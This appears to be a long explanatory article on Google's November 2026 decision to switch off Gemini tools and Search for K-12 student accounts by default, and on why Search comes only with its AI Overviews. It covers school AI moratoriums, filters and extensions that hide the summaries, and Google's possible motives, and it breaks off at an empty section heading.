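# The debate over why Google tied Search to AI in schools

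## What did Google tell schools in November 2026?

On 3 November 2026 Google announced that it will switch off four products on the student accounts it supplies to K-12 schools (kindergarten through high school, roughly ages 5 to 18) until someone at the school turns them on. Three are AI tools, and the fourth is Google Search. A school that wants Search back must also take the AI features inside it, because Google will not offer schools a version without them. This rule (the Search condition) started an argument among politicians, school leaders, parents' groups and critics of educational technology (edtech) about why Google would want it.

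### The products

Schools mostly use Google through Google Workspace for Education, a package of accounts and software that includes Gmail, the word processor Docs, and Google Classroom, where teachers set assignments and students hand them in. Google says 150 million students and teachers use Classroom worldwide, according to the Associated Press article *Google will cut off search access for students* (Ortutay, 2026). Many American students work on a Chromebook, a low-cost laptop that runs Google's ChromeOS. US schools issue Chromebooks more often than any other device, according to AFP's *Google To Turn Off its AI Tools For School Children By Default* (2026).

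Students sign in with a school account, and an administrator, usually someone in the district's IT office, decides which services that account can open. From a settings page, the administrator can turn a service on or off for everybody or only for one group, such as students under 18. Google's guide for parents lists Search, Maps and the Play app store among the services outside Workspace that administrators can control this way. Schools could therefore already turn Search off, and the November announcement changes only its default setting.

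Gemini is Google's family of AI models and also the chatbot that runs on them. Gemini in Classroom is a tab in Classroom where a student can select course materials and have the chatbot make flashcards or a practice quiz from them. With Gemini Notebook, a student loads documents the teacher has handed out and gets study guides, audio summaries or infographics based on them.

Search has AI of its own. AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries above the links on a results page, and AI Mode answers questions in a conversation. In August, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for children, was already warning that no parent, administrator or student could turn off the AI in Search. Even before November, therefore, people had to take Search with its AI or not use it at all, but few outside the field had paid much attention to this while Search was simply available.

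### The announcement

Google announced the change in a blog post, *Designing responsible AI for learning*, by Chris Phillips, its vice president and general manager for education (Phillips, 2026). Phillips presented new study features first, then wrote that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search would be "entirely off" for K-12 student accounts until administrators "explicitly turn them on". Schwartz (2026) quoted this passage at length in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*. Phillips also wrote that Google had listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers, and that it wanted school leaders to use AI in classrooms as they saw fit.

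Phillips told *The New York Times* that Search belongs on a list of AI tools because "Search and A.I. are deeply integrated," as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Will Turn Off Search For Schools That Reject AI* (2026). Phillips added that students at a school that has banned AI will not have Search and will see "a message from their school" that it is not available. Because the message comes from the school, students who read it will think the school decided to remove Search, which in a narrow sense will be true.

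Schools will be able to turn Search, Gemini, Gemini Notebook and the Classroom tab on or off separately, according to Ortutay's version of the Associated Press story. A district can therefore have Search without the other three, but Search itself will include AI features. Radar Digital's *Google will block Search in schools that refuse AI* (2026) adds that Search will come in two modes, both with AI. ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026), an early version of the Associated Press story published a day before Ortutay's, was less exact. It reported that opting out of AI tools would mean losing Search, which could suggest that a school has to accept the Gemini chatbot to keep Search.

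This makes the condition narrower than the headlines suggested, but no easier for some districts. A school that objects only to children chatting with Gemini can keep Search and lose nothing, but a school that wants no generative AI (AI that writes text or makes images) in front of students has no setting that lets it keep Google's search engine. David Ross (2026), who writes about teaching, drew the same distinction for educators that week in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* He pointed out that separate controls for separate products do not help a district that objects to the AI inside one of them.

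Some reports also overstated the change. Ortutay wrote that schools cannot turn off AI altogether if they want to use Google products. But Phillips's list of four does not include Gmail, Docs or Classroom itself, so a district that leaves all four switched off still has the software its teachers use to set and collect work.

The most prominent study features are called Guided Learning. The AI is supposed to coach a student through a problem with step-by-step questions, without giving the finished answer. Google is adding it to Classroom worldwide and piloting it in Search at selected US schools, Rojas (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*. In Search, it will start when Google's systems detect certain kinds of homework request. Schwartz quotes Phillips's examples of a student who pastes in a hard physics problem and another who asks for help with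 a book report. Both would get prompts to work through the task. The pilot was due to begin later in November and expand to more districts in the coming months, after teachers had given feedback.

On the same day that Google offered schools a switch for Search, it added Guided Learning to the AI features that come with Search. Google can fairly present Guided Learning as an answer to the complaint that AI Overviews do children's homework for them, but it doesn't help a district that has decided its students should not use generative AI.

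### When it starts

The start date is less settled than most of the coverage implies. McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, put the change early in 2027, and Slashdot's summary of the *Times* report gives the same timing. But two days after the announcement, AFP reported that Google had not yet set a date. The company told the agency only that the new controls would go worldwide, beginning in the United States. Phillips also gives no start date in the post's passage on the switches, promising only more specifics "in the coming months" so that schools have time to prepare.

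These accounts can all be true. Early 2027 looks like a target for American schools, and no school had an exact date to plan around when the reports came out. NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026) still described the change as "forthcoming" on 13 November. If Google keeps to the target, the change will take effect in the middle of the school year, after teachers have built their lessons around what students can open.

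### One district, followed through

In a hypothetical district that has barred students from generative AI for the year, Google's change turns off all four products on every student account. The administrator leaves three of them off because they are AI tools the district has already banned. Turning on the fourth, Search, would show AI Overviews to children the school board has just promised to keep away from AI, so the administrator leaves that off too.

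The next morning, a seventh grader signs in to a Chromebook with a school account, tries to look up the causes of the Dust Bowl on Google, and gets a notice that Search is not available. Classroom and Docs still open. At home, on a parent's phone with a personal account, Google Search works as before, including the AI summary, because the new default covers only accounts that schools manage.

The district cannot keep both its ban as written and the search engine its teachers are used to. It could use another search engine, as Ross notes, but somebody has to check each one for AI features, privacy practices and compatibility with the school's systems. Or it could turn on Google Search and rewrite the ban to allow AI Overviews.

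A second district, with no AI policy, would also start with the setting off, because that is the default for everyone. If its administrator misses the notice, its students lose Search too, even though nobody there rejected anything. This case gets little coverage, but it may be the more common one in the first weeks, depending on how well Google warns people.

### The months before

In November 2026, Google reversed the direction it had taken three months earlier, when it moved toward having AI on unless a school objected.

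On 4 August, Google (2026) told administrators in a product bulletin that Gemini in Classroom, a tab previously limited to teachers and higher education students aged 18 and over, would open to students of all ages. The change would reach the web from 10 August and phones from 17 August, and the tab would be on by default. It would appear only for students whose administrators had already given them Gemini or Gemini Notebook, and it would stay off where a district had turned Gemini in Classroom off for students. Because of the default, if a district had approved Gemini earlier, perhaps with older students in mind, younger students would also get the Classroom tab unless an administrator turned it off.

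In August, Google brought Gemini into Classroom, where students find their assignments. News reports have tended to describe this as the first time Google let under-18s use the chatbot at school, and Ortutay wrote that Google had until then allowed it only for students 18 or older. That is not quite right, because Google's own review of 2025 lists the Gemini app as available to users of all ages. The August change was still a big increase in students' exposure to the chatbot.

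Whether schools had fair warning is in dispute. Google says it announced the plan in a June blog post and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time, according to the Education Week article *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026). One Google post from that month, *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* (Mennuti, 2026), is about AI activities that teachers set and supervise. It does not mention opening the tab to younger students, but it refers readers to a longer launch guide. An administrator who relied on that post would have learned of the change from the August bulletin, six days before it began.

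Some heard later than that, including Michael Martin, the new principal of a high school in Plymouth, Ohio, who found out from a news story. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, told Jiang that schools normally take time to evaluate a new tool before adopting it, but this time they had to decide almost immediately whether to block it. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission." Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, by contrast, is off by default for school students, and an administrator can turn it on only for those aged 13 and up. Anthropic bars minors from using its Claude chatbot. In November Google adopted a default similar to Microsoft's for its AI tools and applied it to Search as well.

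By then, the country's two largest school districts had acted on their own. On 2 September, New York City announced a moratorium for the 2026–27 school year on generative AI that students use directly. It applies from 2-K, the city's classes for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. It affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the system's enrollment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High schools may run pilots for at most 50,000 students, with tools from Quill, Edia, Brisk Teaching, Playlab and Intel. The city makes exceptions for students with disabilities who need assistive technology, for multilingual learners and for career programs such as computer science. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons.

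In March the city had proposed much looser guidance, which left most student use to the judgment of individual teachers, but it shelved that draft after parents protested. Gioino (2026), in *Mamdani to New York City kids*, reports that a coalition of more than 250 experts and advocacy organizations had asked for a five-year halt, and a majority of the City Council had asked for two years. Mayor Zohran Mamdani settled on a one-year halt.

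Los Angeles went further in the same week, and with less warning. The district placed a one-year moratorium on generative AI on its devices for all students, an estimated 378,000, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reported that software now blocks generative AI tools on student laptops and tablets, and that the decision surprised the school board as well as parents. Ortutay describes both cities' bans as covering elementary and middle schools. That fits New York, but according to local and specialist reporting, the Los Angeles block also covers high schoolers.

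The two policies cover nearly a million children and put both districts close to the position of the imaginary one above. New York's moratorium extends to all software that uses student-facing generative AI, which, read literally, includes a search engine that writes a summary at the top of the page. Both policies are meant to last the school year, so a Google rollout in early 2027 would come while they are in force. Both cities blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022, but had softened their positions by the following summer. This time parents' groups are watching, and Mills Rodrigo expects organized opposition to any reversal.

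Before Phillips's post appeared, many people in education had been asking for AI that stays off until a school chooses it, which the post now offered. Jodi Carreon, who runs the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens, told NPR she was excited at first to read that schools could turn the AI off, but then she read that Search was tied to it. Within days, Mamdani and others were accusing Google of using monopoly power to push AI into schools. Google continued to say that Search and the AI are too closely joined to separate.

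Neither statement quite answers the question that teachers and edtech critics were asking, which was why a school can't have the list of links without the AI on top. A school can have Classroom without the Gemini tab, and a Chromebook on which Gemini never opens. One critic quoted in *Fortune*'s *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) could see what Google stood to gain as a business, "but from a pure learning angle, why?"

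## What reason does Google give, and who accepts it?

Google made two separate decisions in November, the off-by-default setting and the Search condition. In public, it has mostly defended the new default. It has given only one reason for the Search condition, in a newspaper interview with its education chief.

### Google's reasons

Google mostly cites control. "We believe schools should have control over AI in their classrooms," Phillips wrote in the announcement. The new default supports this. In August, a district that missed a notice from Google could get AI tools it never chose, and that will no longer happen. This protection is useful where one person manages every laptop and account.

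The control argument is a weak justification for the Search condition. If Google wants schools to decide about AI for themselves, a separate switch for AI Overviews would give them more control than a single switch for the whole search engine. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026), makes this point. It reports that Google said it wanted to give schools more choice, but "the choice to turn off AI altogether is ..."

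Google also says it acted on what it heard from schools and policymakers. CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026) describes this as a survey of administrators and teachers, though Phillips's passage on the switches gives no survey results. Google had heard from both groups by then. New York and Los Angeles had announced their moratoriums in September. *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026) reports that on 28 October, six days before the announcement, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed Google about the risks of AI in schools and asked it to explain its research.

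Outside pressure probably explains the new default, especially since Google had been moving the other way three months earlier. But it doesn't explain the Search condition, because the two districts and Common Sense Media wanted children to see less AI, and the condition keeps AI in Search.

Google answered its critics on the day of the announcement in a post on X, quoted in *Google offers tepid response to accusations it would hold Search hostage* (Farrell, 2026). The company said that the Gemini chatbot and Gemini Notebook would be off by default and that "schools are in control." It also promised to make Search "better for learning" by bringing Guided Learning to AI Overviews and AI Mode. Farrell thought Google had ignored the actual complaint, which was about losing Search.

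The promise about Search is still worth taking seriously, because AI could be good for students who search. Three quarters of American children aged 9 to 17 use the AI summaries in search results, according to a Common Sense Media survey cited in PBS's *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*. A school's ban doesn't apply to phones at home, and a school search engine that coaches students might do them more good than the ordinary summaries they see there. If the pilot goes well, schools would have a reason to choose Search with AI, but that wouldn't explain why Google offers them no alternative.

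ABC News points out that the blog post does not state the Search condition outright. The only reason Google has given for the condition is Phillips's remark to *The New York Times* that Search and AI are "deeply integrated."

Combined with the control argument, this makes a reasonable case. Schools want AI to stay off until they choose it, and Search now contains AI, so Google would break its promise on the first day if it left Search on. Anyone who objected in August to AI arriving by default should accept this. It explains why Search is on the list of four, but not why Google won't supply a version without AI that could stay off the list.

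Four months before the announcement, Google was already telling families who disliked the AI in Search that they could turn Search off. When Common Sense Media criticized the AI in July, Google replied that Search had safety guardrails and that "parents have controls to turn Search off," as Education Week (2026) quoted it. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, a help page for the general public, describes AI Overviews as a "core" feature of Search that people cannot turn off, although it also explains how to filter each search down to plain links.

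One of the harsher readings of the policy comes from Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board. She said at a committee meeting on 13 November that "the timing is not coincidental," according to Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*. She argued that the two largest districts had taken a stand against AI and a vendor was now trying to overrule them. The bans may well have influenced when Google made its announcement, but Google was already applying the same rule to everybody else before September, so it did not invent the rule in response to them.

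Google's stated reason, that AI is "deeply integrated" into Search, is vague. It could mean that Google's engineers cannot remove the AI, or that they can but the company prefers not to. ABC News attributes both positions to Google in the same story, reporting in one place that Google says the separation is not possible and in another that Google says it will not do it.

### A concession, badly explained?

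Rubin gives a more sympathetic account of the policy in *Google Says Schools Can't Have Search Without AI*, a 19 November article in the education news outlet EdSurge. Some education nonprofits that promote responsible technology use in schools think Google finally gave districts the off switch they had asked for but explained it poorly.

Google explained the condition poorly. Its blog post didn't state it, so many people learned of it from news reports, some of which were wrong. CBS News reported on 3 November that schools would lose Search if they declined AI tools such as Classroom and Notebook. Six days later, CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026) again said that schools had to provide Classroom to keep Search. Access to Search depends on neither tool, and Google could have prevented the confusion with one more sentence in the post.

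It is more doubtful that districts got the off switch they wanted. In 2025, Google told schools in *How we're working to keep students safe in the AI age* that its Gemini chatbot was off by default for teenage students until administrators turned it on. The November setting looks like a return to that policy after the August change to Classroom, so it is a smaller concession than it seems to somebody who started following the story in August.

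It is fairly clear that some districts wanted to turn off the AI in Search but keep the search engine, because they had built tools to do this themselves. Months before the announcement, Fairfax County in Virginia had developed a browser plug-in that hides the AI answers in students' search results, Rubin reports, and a Michigan district had published a similar tool for anyone to use. Google instead offered these districts a way to turn off the whole search engine, which they could already do.

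Tammy Wincup has defended Google on the record. She is chief executive of Securly, which sells web filters and student-monitoring software to schools. Wincup told Rubin that she understood why districts wanted control, and that the new policy was "honestly a reaction from Google that heard them." The size of the backlash surprised her, because for decades companies like hers have adapted technology for schools.

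Wincup works with school districts, so her account of what they had been asking Google for has some value. She also has a product to sell. On 4 November, the day after Google's announcement, Securly announced that its filter now blocks AI Overviews as well as AI Mode. If Google offered schools a Search without AI, they would have one less reason to buy that filter. Wincup may still be right about Google's intentions. But her point about decades of adaptation is mainly evidence that schools can cope with Google's condition, usually by paying someone, and doesn't give Google a reason to impose it.

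Hank Thiele, an Illinois superintendent who doesn't sell filtering software, thinks Google may have done "a lot of damage" to the trust it has built in education, though he told NPR that the company has always been a great partner. He has worked with Google's school products for almost two decades and wants his district, which is made up entirely of high schools, to be ahead on AI.

Thiele's criticism partly matches the sympathetic account. He thinks Google bungled its messaging and should have told schools "Our bad," and he expects the company to listen to feedback. But he also objects to the rule itself, which he calls an "AI or nothing" approach, and better messaging would not fix that. To address this objection, Google would have to offer schools something in between. His objection is harder for Google to dismiss than a politician's because he likes the company and wants his students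 to use AI.

Patricia Burch, an education professor at the University of Southern California, also accepts that Google has made concessions, but calls them "very late in the game." Burch told Rubin that the important decisions come earlier, when a company designs a product and when a district negotiates its contract. On that view, a switch lets an administrator accept or reject Google's design but not shape it. Washenko (2026) reports in *Employees call out Google over AI Search in schools* that the Alphabet Workers Union, whose members work for Google and its parent company, also voiced concern about bundling the AI with Search.

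### Who is responsible for what students see?

An opt-in also affects who is responsible when a student sees something false or harmful. Robbie Torney raised this question for Common Sense Media in August, but about features that are on by default. Torney complained that Google kept adding features to student accounts and leaving IT administrators to notice them.

That criticism doesn't fully apply to the November change, because an administrator who doesn't notice it will now leave the AI off. Google has dealt with the problem Torney described, but the opt-in creates another. Once an administrator turns Search on, Google can say that the school chose AI Overviews for its students, which is formally true. Treating the opt-in as the school's choice seems fair enough for the Gemini chatbot, which a school can refuse separately. It is much less fair for Search, because an administrator who doesn't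 want to be responsible for the summaries has to give up the search engine.

NPR reported that parents in North Carolina sued Google the day after the announcement, saying that Gemini had helped their 13-year-old daughter plan her suicide on a school-issued Chromebook. A company facing such a claim might well want a record that the school chose to turn a product on. But there is no direct evidence that Google chose the opt-in for this reason, and it already had one for teenagers using Gemini in 2025. The suit also concerns the chatbot, not Search.

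Schools and their suppliers now do the work of separating Search from its AI. Rubin suggests that district leaders may care more about who should have to do this than about whether anyone can. In mid-November the Los Angeles school district disabled AI Overviews on its own devices, probably with a third-party tool, according to ABC News. Its students now have something close to the product Google says it won't offer, and the district is responsible for maintaining it.

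### What Google has not answered

Google's later statements add little. A spokesperson told EdSurge that the company hears parents' and teachers' concerns about students using AI as a shortcut, and that "we share the same goal: help students learn." The statement may be sincere, but as Rubin quotes it, it doesn't explain why Search should come only with AI.

NPR asked Google whether the policy had anything to do with two recent antitrust cases over AI Overviews that Google had persuaded a court to dismiss. Google referred NPR to its original announcement and did not respond to the additional questions. Companies often refuse to discuss litigation with reporters whether or not they have something to hide, so this silence is weak evidence for any theory, though Google did pass up a chance to deny the connection.

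On 9 November, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, urging him to reverse the policy and giving Google until 30 November to answer. No reply was public by early December, though Google may have answered his office privately.

Google showed no sign of reversing the rule either. On 1 December, the day after Markey's deadline, Merod reported that schools still had to use Google Search with AI or not at all, and that large districts were taking a harder line against it. Thiele's prediction that Google would listen had not come true by then, but Google did not plan to start the rollout until early 2027 and could still change the rule before it took effect.

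## Can Google Search be separated from its AI features?

The public evidence mostly suggests that Google is able to take the AI out of Search but unwilling to. If it were unable to, that alone would explain the Search condition. Users can already get results without AI Overviews one search at a time, and until recently Google ran Search without AI Overviews for whole groups of users. It is harder to tell from outside how much work a proper switch for schools would take.

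### How a results page comes together

Google's software copies pages from across the web and stores them in an index before anyone searches. When a student searches for the causes of the Dust Bowl, Google finds the matching pages, ranks them and sends back a list of links. AI has been part of this process for years. Since 2019, for instance, Google has used a language model named BERT to help work out what a query means.

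An AI Overview is a short answer that a Gemini model writes using pages Search has found, and Google puts it above the links. Search can find those pages without generating an overview. Some searches already return links without one, because Google says on its help page that overviews appear when its systems judge that generative AI would be "especially helpful."

"Deeply integrated" fairly describes machine learning's role in Search ranking. Removing all machine learning from Search would probably mean rebuilding much of it, and the results would get worse. But the districts with AI bans object to generated text, which means AI Overviews and AI Mode, and would presumably be happy to keep the ranking as it is.

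Web filters could once reliably block Google's AI summary without blocking the search links. Mandeep Singh, who works for Netskope, a company that sells web filtering to businesses, explained how in *Google Search AI Overview* (2026). The browser loaded the links and then requested the summary separately, so that the page would not freeze while the AI was working, and a filter could block the address of that second request. Singh warned that this no longer works reliably because Google has changed how it delivers the summary. If the separate request fails, the summary may now arrive with the main page or from another address.

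Singh doesn't suggest that Google did this to defeat filters, and a backup route also helps people who want the summary. But the change affects what "integrated" can mean, because Google's engineers decide how tightly to join the summary to the page and have changed that decision at least once.

### Hiding the summary on arrival

Google can choose not to generate the AI summary, or someone else can use software to hide it when the page reaches the student's device. The student sees much the same page either way. But if the summary is only hidden, Google still receives the question, its model may still write an answer, and Google may still send that answer to the device.

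Hiding AI answers can be very simple. *Bye Bye, Google AI*, a browser extension with 100,000 users, just marks certain areas of the results page as hidden, according to its developer's description on the Chrome Web Store. Another tool, listed on Firefox Browser Add-ons, removes the summary after the page has loaded, and its developer warns that on slow connections "you might see it flash for a moment." Hiding the answers is enough for a district that only wants to keep students from reading them, but it would not satisfy a district whose rules forbid sending children's questions to an AI model.

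Fairfax County has a plug-in of this kind. The district, the ninth largest in the country, told Rubin after the November announcement that it was reviewing Google's changes and how they might affect its technology policy.

The Michigan district with a similar tool is Niles Community Schools. Jim Tyler, its director of technology, posted the source code of a browser extension with instructions for installing it on one computer or across a district through Google's administrator console, and for preventing students from switching it off. In the store listing, *Hide AI Overview* (JamesTyler, 2026), Tyler says the extension removes AI Overviews and AI Mode from the results so that students will engage with primary sources. Version 1.0 is dated 23 January 2026 and takes up about 16 kilobytes. The extension directory Chromeboard's *Hide Ai Overview* (2026) lists more than 2,000 users, though Rubin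 could not establish whether any are schools.

Securly (2026), whose web filter can block or alter pages on student devices, extended the filter's "Restrict AI Mode" setting to cover AI Overviews. It makes sense that a filter would deal with AI Mode first. Google adds a marker ("udm=50") to the web address when a user opens AI Mode, and a filter can block any address that contains it, as vshahrokhkhani explains in a guide for customers of the firewall maker Fortinet. Los Angeles had already disabled AI Mode for students at the start of the school year. An AI Overview appears on the same page as the links, not at a separate address that the student visits, so a filter has to intercept the summary as it loads or remove it from the page.

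All three tools need Google Search to be on. Once the new policy takes effect, a district that wants to hide the AI will first have to opt in to Search with AI, so its school board could end up formally approving a feature that its IT department then removes.

### When Google changes the page

An extension finds the summary by looking for particular pieces of the results page, so it can stop working when Google rearranges them. The Niles instructions warn that this happens often and explain what to do. TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026) notes that the Fairfax plug-in has the same weakness because it depends on how Google structures its results.

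On 24 March 2026, Harshal Thavrani noticed that students at a school using a similar product, Safe Doc, were seeing AI Overviews even though the school had set it to block them. AI Mode was still hidden. According to *Safe Docs Not blocking AI Overview despite the setting being on* (Thavrani, 2026), the maker reproduced the fault within the hour and announced a fix the next day, which it said could take up to three business days to reach every device. Despite this quick response, students had the summaries for at least a day, and possibly longer, since the failure triggered no alert and someone had to notice it.

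Three weeks later, Thavrani reported the same problem again and suspected that Google was making sure everyone used its AI. The maker could not reproduce the fault this time. Its product manager replied that Google updates Search from time to time and might be releasing a new version gradually. This explanation is more likely, but it is also a problem for schools, because during a gradual release the tool can work in the maker's office while failing in a classroom.

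Customers of another school filter, Lightspeed, have asked for a way to block Google's AI summaries. Fakes told the company in *Block Google AI Summary* that there was "no reliable way" to do this, and Lightspeed marked the request as under review.

These failures are good evidence that hiding the AI features is a poor substitute for a setting that Google supports. The tools break because their makers learn about changes to the page only after Google has made them. Google would not have that problem with its own switch, so the failures give little reason to think that the AI can't be removed from Search.

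### Links without AI, from Google itself

Google has offered a links-only results page since it launched AI Overviews to the general public in the United States in May 2024. After running a search, a user can select the "Web" filter to see text links with no AI Overview. 9to5Google (2024) described the filter as working like the existing ones for images and videos. Google explained in an FAQ, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews FAQs Including Why You Can't Disable AI Overviews* (2024), that for some searches, "some people really want web links."

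The Web filter still worked this way in late November 2026, according to Google's help page. It is the best single piece of evidence against the claim that Search can't run without its AI, because Google's own servers supply the page without the AI features, so nobody has to hide them. The filter has its own marker in the web address ("udm=14"), and a third-party extension that Grivi describes in *DeSlop* can add that marker to every search.

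The filter would work poorly as a school setting. Users have to select it after each search, and a student who wants the AI answer can go back to the ordinary results. It also removes features that schools may want to keep, such as knowledge panels, the boxes of basic facts about a person or place. A district that wants Search as it was a few years ago needs something between the filtered and ordinary results, which Google does not offer.

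Google has already built a version of Search that withheld AI Overviews from minors, which is close to what the districts now want. In December 2024, Google listed countries and territories where AI Overviews were open only to users above 18. Younger users there could presumably still search and get the links and fact boxes without the summary. By 2026, Google's help page had dropped the age limit and listed the feature as available "to all users."

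Until even more recently, whether Google Search came with AI Overviews depended on the country. As of 26 June 2026, Google's list of places with AI Overviews included most of France's neighbors but not France, where people could still use Search. France was on the list by late November.

Google also separated Search from AI Mode by account type at first. It limited AI Mode to personal accounts and people who had signed up for experiments, then extended it to Workspace accounts in the United States on 2 July 2025 (PPC Land, 2025).

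Of these arrangements, only the Web filter clearly survives in late 2026. The others ended because Google expanded its AI features, and Google may since have rebuilt Search in ways that would make the earlier arrangements hard to bring back. But the French case is only months old, so any rebuilding would have to be very recent.

Google's statements have changed less than its product. Since 2024 it has said that people can't turn AI Overviews off, and it has usually compared them to knowledge panels, which have no off switch either. In that comparison, "can't" seems to mean that Google provides no setting. The 2024 list of questions included "Why can't I disable AI Overviews?", and Google answered that it had tested the feature extensively and wanted to help people find information quickly and reliably, but didn't mention a technical obstacle. When Kerr asked Google that question for NPR in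 November, in *Google's AI Overview has no opt-out*, a spokesman said that people found the tool helpful and that the links were still there, but didn't say why there was no opt-out. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, also had AI answers and let people turn them off.

Google made a stronger claim during the schools dispute. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Google insisted AI Overviews were now an integral part of Search and that it could not separate them. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the Web filter. Google may mean that separating them would make Search worse, but a school might reasonably judge that differently.

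### The switches administrators have had

Before November, administrators could turn off a service called "Search and Assistant," but this did not fully block Search. According to Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users* in July 2026, people whose service was off could still use some Search features, including AI Overviews, and Google would treat them much like someone who had not signed in. Turning Search off therefore mainly unlinked a student's searches from the student's account. The November plan does more than change the default, since students will get a notice instead of results. Schools that wanted that outcome earlier had to block Google's address themselves.

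Administrators never had a comparable control for AI Mode on the results page. A school account administrator asked for one in *Feature Request*, a post on a Google forum, after Google's support staff confirmed that none existed. The school had already blocked the Gemini app, but students could reach a similar chatbot through a button on every search page. Google does have a policy for AI Mode in the Chrome browser, where it is built into the address bar and new tab page. In January 2026, *Removing completely the Use AI mode from Google search widget* (YakovVoloch, 2026) found that this setting did not remove AI Mode from the Google page itself.

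The gap was still there in the summer, when The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google's AI Search poses an "unacceptable risk"* reported that Google had confirmed the AI worked the same way on school accounts as on personal ones. A technology coordinator at a California school said in the March discussion of Safe Doc that he had blocked AI Overviews with Google's administrator controls, but he didn't explain how. He may have set the browser to open the links-only page, which would rely on the Web filter and have the same weaknesses.

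In November, Google began introducing a setting that lets school administrators turn off personalized recommendations in Search for students under 18, according to its *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users*. Schools in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria will get it in 2027. Personalization is a different feature from AI Overviews and may be easier to remove, but the setting still requires Google to identify which accounts belong to schools and which users are minors, and to change Search according to the administrator's choice.

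### What a supported switch would take

To let schools turn off AI in Search, Google needs to recognize a student's account and then return a page without generated text. Google is already committed to building the first part, because the Search condition requires it to identify which students should see a notice in place of Search. The Web filter provides a rough version of the second part.

The remaining work could still be substantial. Students can open AI Mode from the results page, the browser and, on phones, the overviews themselves, where typing a follow-up question starts a chat. AI Overviews can also appear when someone searches with an image. If a switch missed one of these, schools would complain. Google would have to test the AI-free page whenever it changed Search, for as long as schools relied on it. As AI took over more of the page, this would become more like running a second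 search engine. A 16-kilobyte extension that hides a box is weak evidence of how much work this would take, or of whether Google's systems are still separate parts underneath.

Ortutay and colleagues report that hundreds of Google employees signed a petition in November urging the company to let schools turn off the AI features "without disrupting their ability to use search as a whole." Employees would be unlikely to ask for something they knew to be impossible, but many of the signers may not work on Search and would have no special knowledge of what the change would involve.

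Google can supply its links without the AI summary, and schools can use them that way, so the Search condition is a choice. Google may have made it to avoid a real engineering expense. It could support that explanation by saying what would break or how much a switch would cost, but describing the AI as "deeply integrated" doesn't provide either detail.

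## Does Google want to raise AI use and win future customers?

Google almost certainly wants more people to use AI in Search, and it has a financial reason to. This partly explains the Search condition, but not why Google switched its AI tools off by default. An internal document supports the theory that Google is also training future customers, but it dates from 2020, and its reasoning would favor keeping Search in schools on almost any terms. The theories that Google is saving money or wants students' data are weaker.

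*A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026), an article in the education news outlet Chalkbeat, starts with a search for "mitochondria." Google returns a diagram and a short list of what mitochondria do, citing Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica. A student could find the same facts by clicking on either source, so Altavena reasonably asks why a few bullet points matter so much to Google.

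### Getting people to use AI now

Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist and former teacher, told Rogelberg his guess was that Google was "doubling down as much as they can" to force people to use AI.

Technology reporters saw the same pressure on schools. McNeal thought losing Search would hurt any school so much that some might reluctantly accept Google's conditions. Holt (2026), in *Google says students in schools that ban AI won't have access*, called the policy another example of how closely Google has tied Search to its AI products. Both describe what the policy does, but neither claims to know why Google adopted it. Google could surely foresee that some schools would give in, but that would be true even if it adopted the policy for engineering reasons.

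Google's changes to Search outside schools are better evidence. In May 2026 it redesigned the search box to take longer questions, pictures, videos and files, and began merging AI with ordinary web search. Michigan Public's *Ask AI or just Google it?*, an NPR story, quotes Liz Reid, who oversees Search, saying that people want "a mix of both" AI and the web. Reid also said that people who ask questions in ordinary language reveal more about what they want, including when they have moved from researching to buying, "and so we can put better ads."

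Reid's remark supports the commercial theory better than anything the critics have said, because Reid is the executive in charge of Search. But the remark was about shoppers, and a seventh grader looking up the Dust Bowl isn't shopping. Google has also long stated in its privacy notice for school accounts that it does not use K-12 students' personal information to target ads.

Students are also a small part of Google's audience. *Fortune* measures the company's stake in schools by the size of the Chromebook market, which it puts at $14 billion, citing a statistics website. That is a poor guide to what Google earns, because companies such as Samsung make many of the laptops. The number of students is more useful. More than 35 million US students use Google's education products, according to a complaint that eight parents filed against Google on 1 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *Parents sue Google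 to force Gemini out of US classrooms*).

Google doesn't need schools to make its AI usage figures look good. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in July 2025 that AI Overviews had more than two billion monthly users. If all 35 million students stopped seeing AI Overviews, at home as well as at school, Google would lose less than 2% of that audience. The New York and Los Angeles moratoriums cover just under a million children, or about 0.05% of the audience, and the actual loss is smaller because these children can still see AI Overviews at home.

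An exception for schools could still matter to Google because others might then ask for one. If a district could have Search without AI, parents might want the same thing at home, and employers might want it at work. Adults' searches bring in the advertising money, so a general off switch could cost Google far more than anything that happens in classrooms. This is a more plausible motive than the number of students, but it is an inference, since no public document shows that Google reasoned this way. Google also used to withhold AI Overviews from minors in some countries without offering adults a switch, so an exception for schools wouldn't necessarily lead to one for adults.

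### Competing for classrooms

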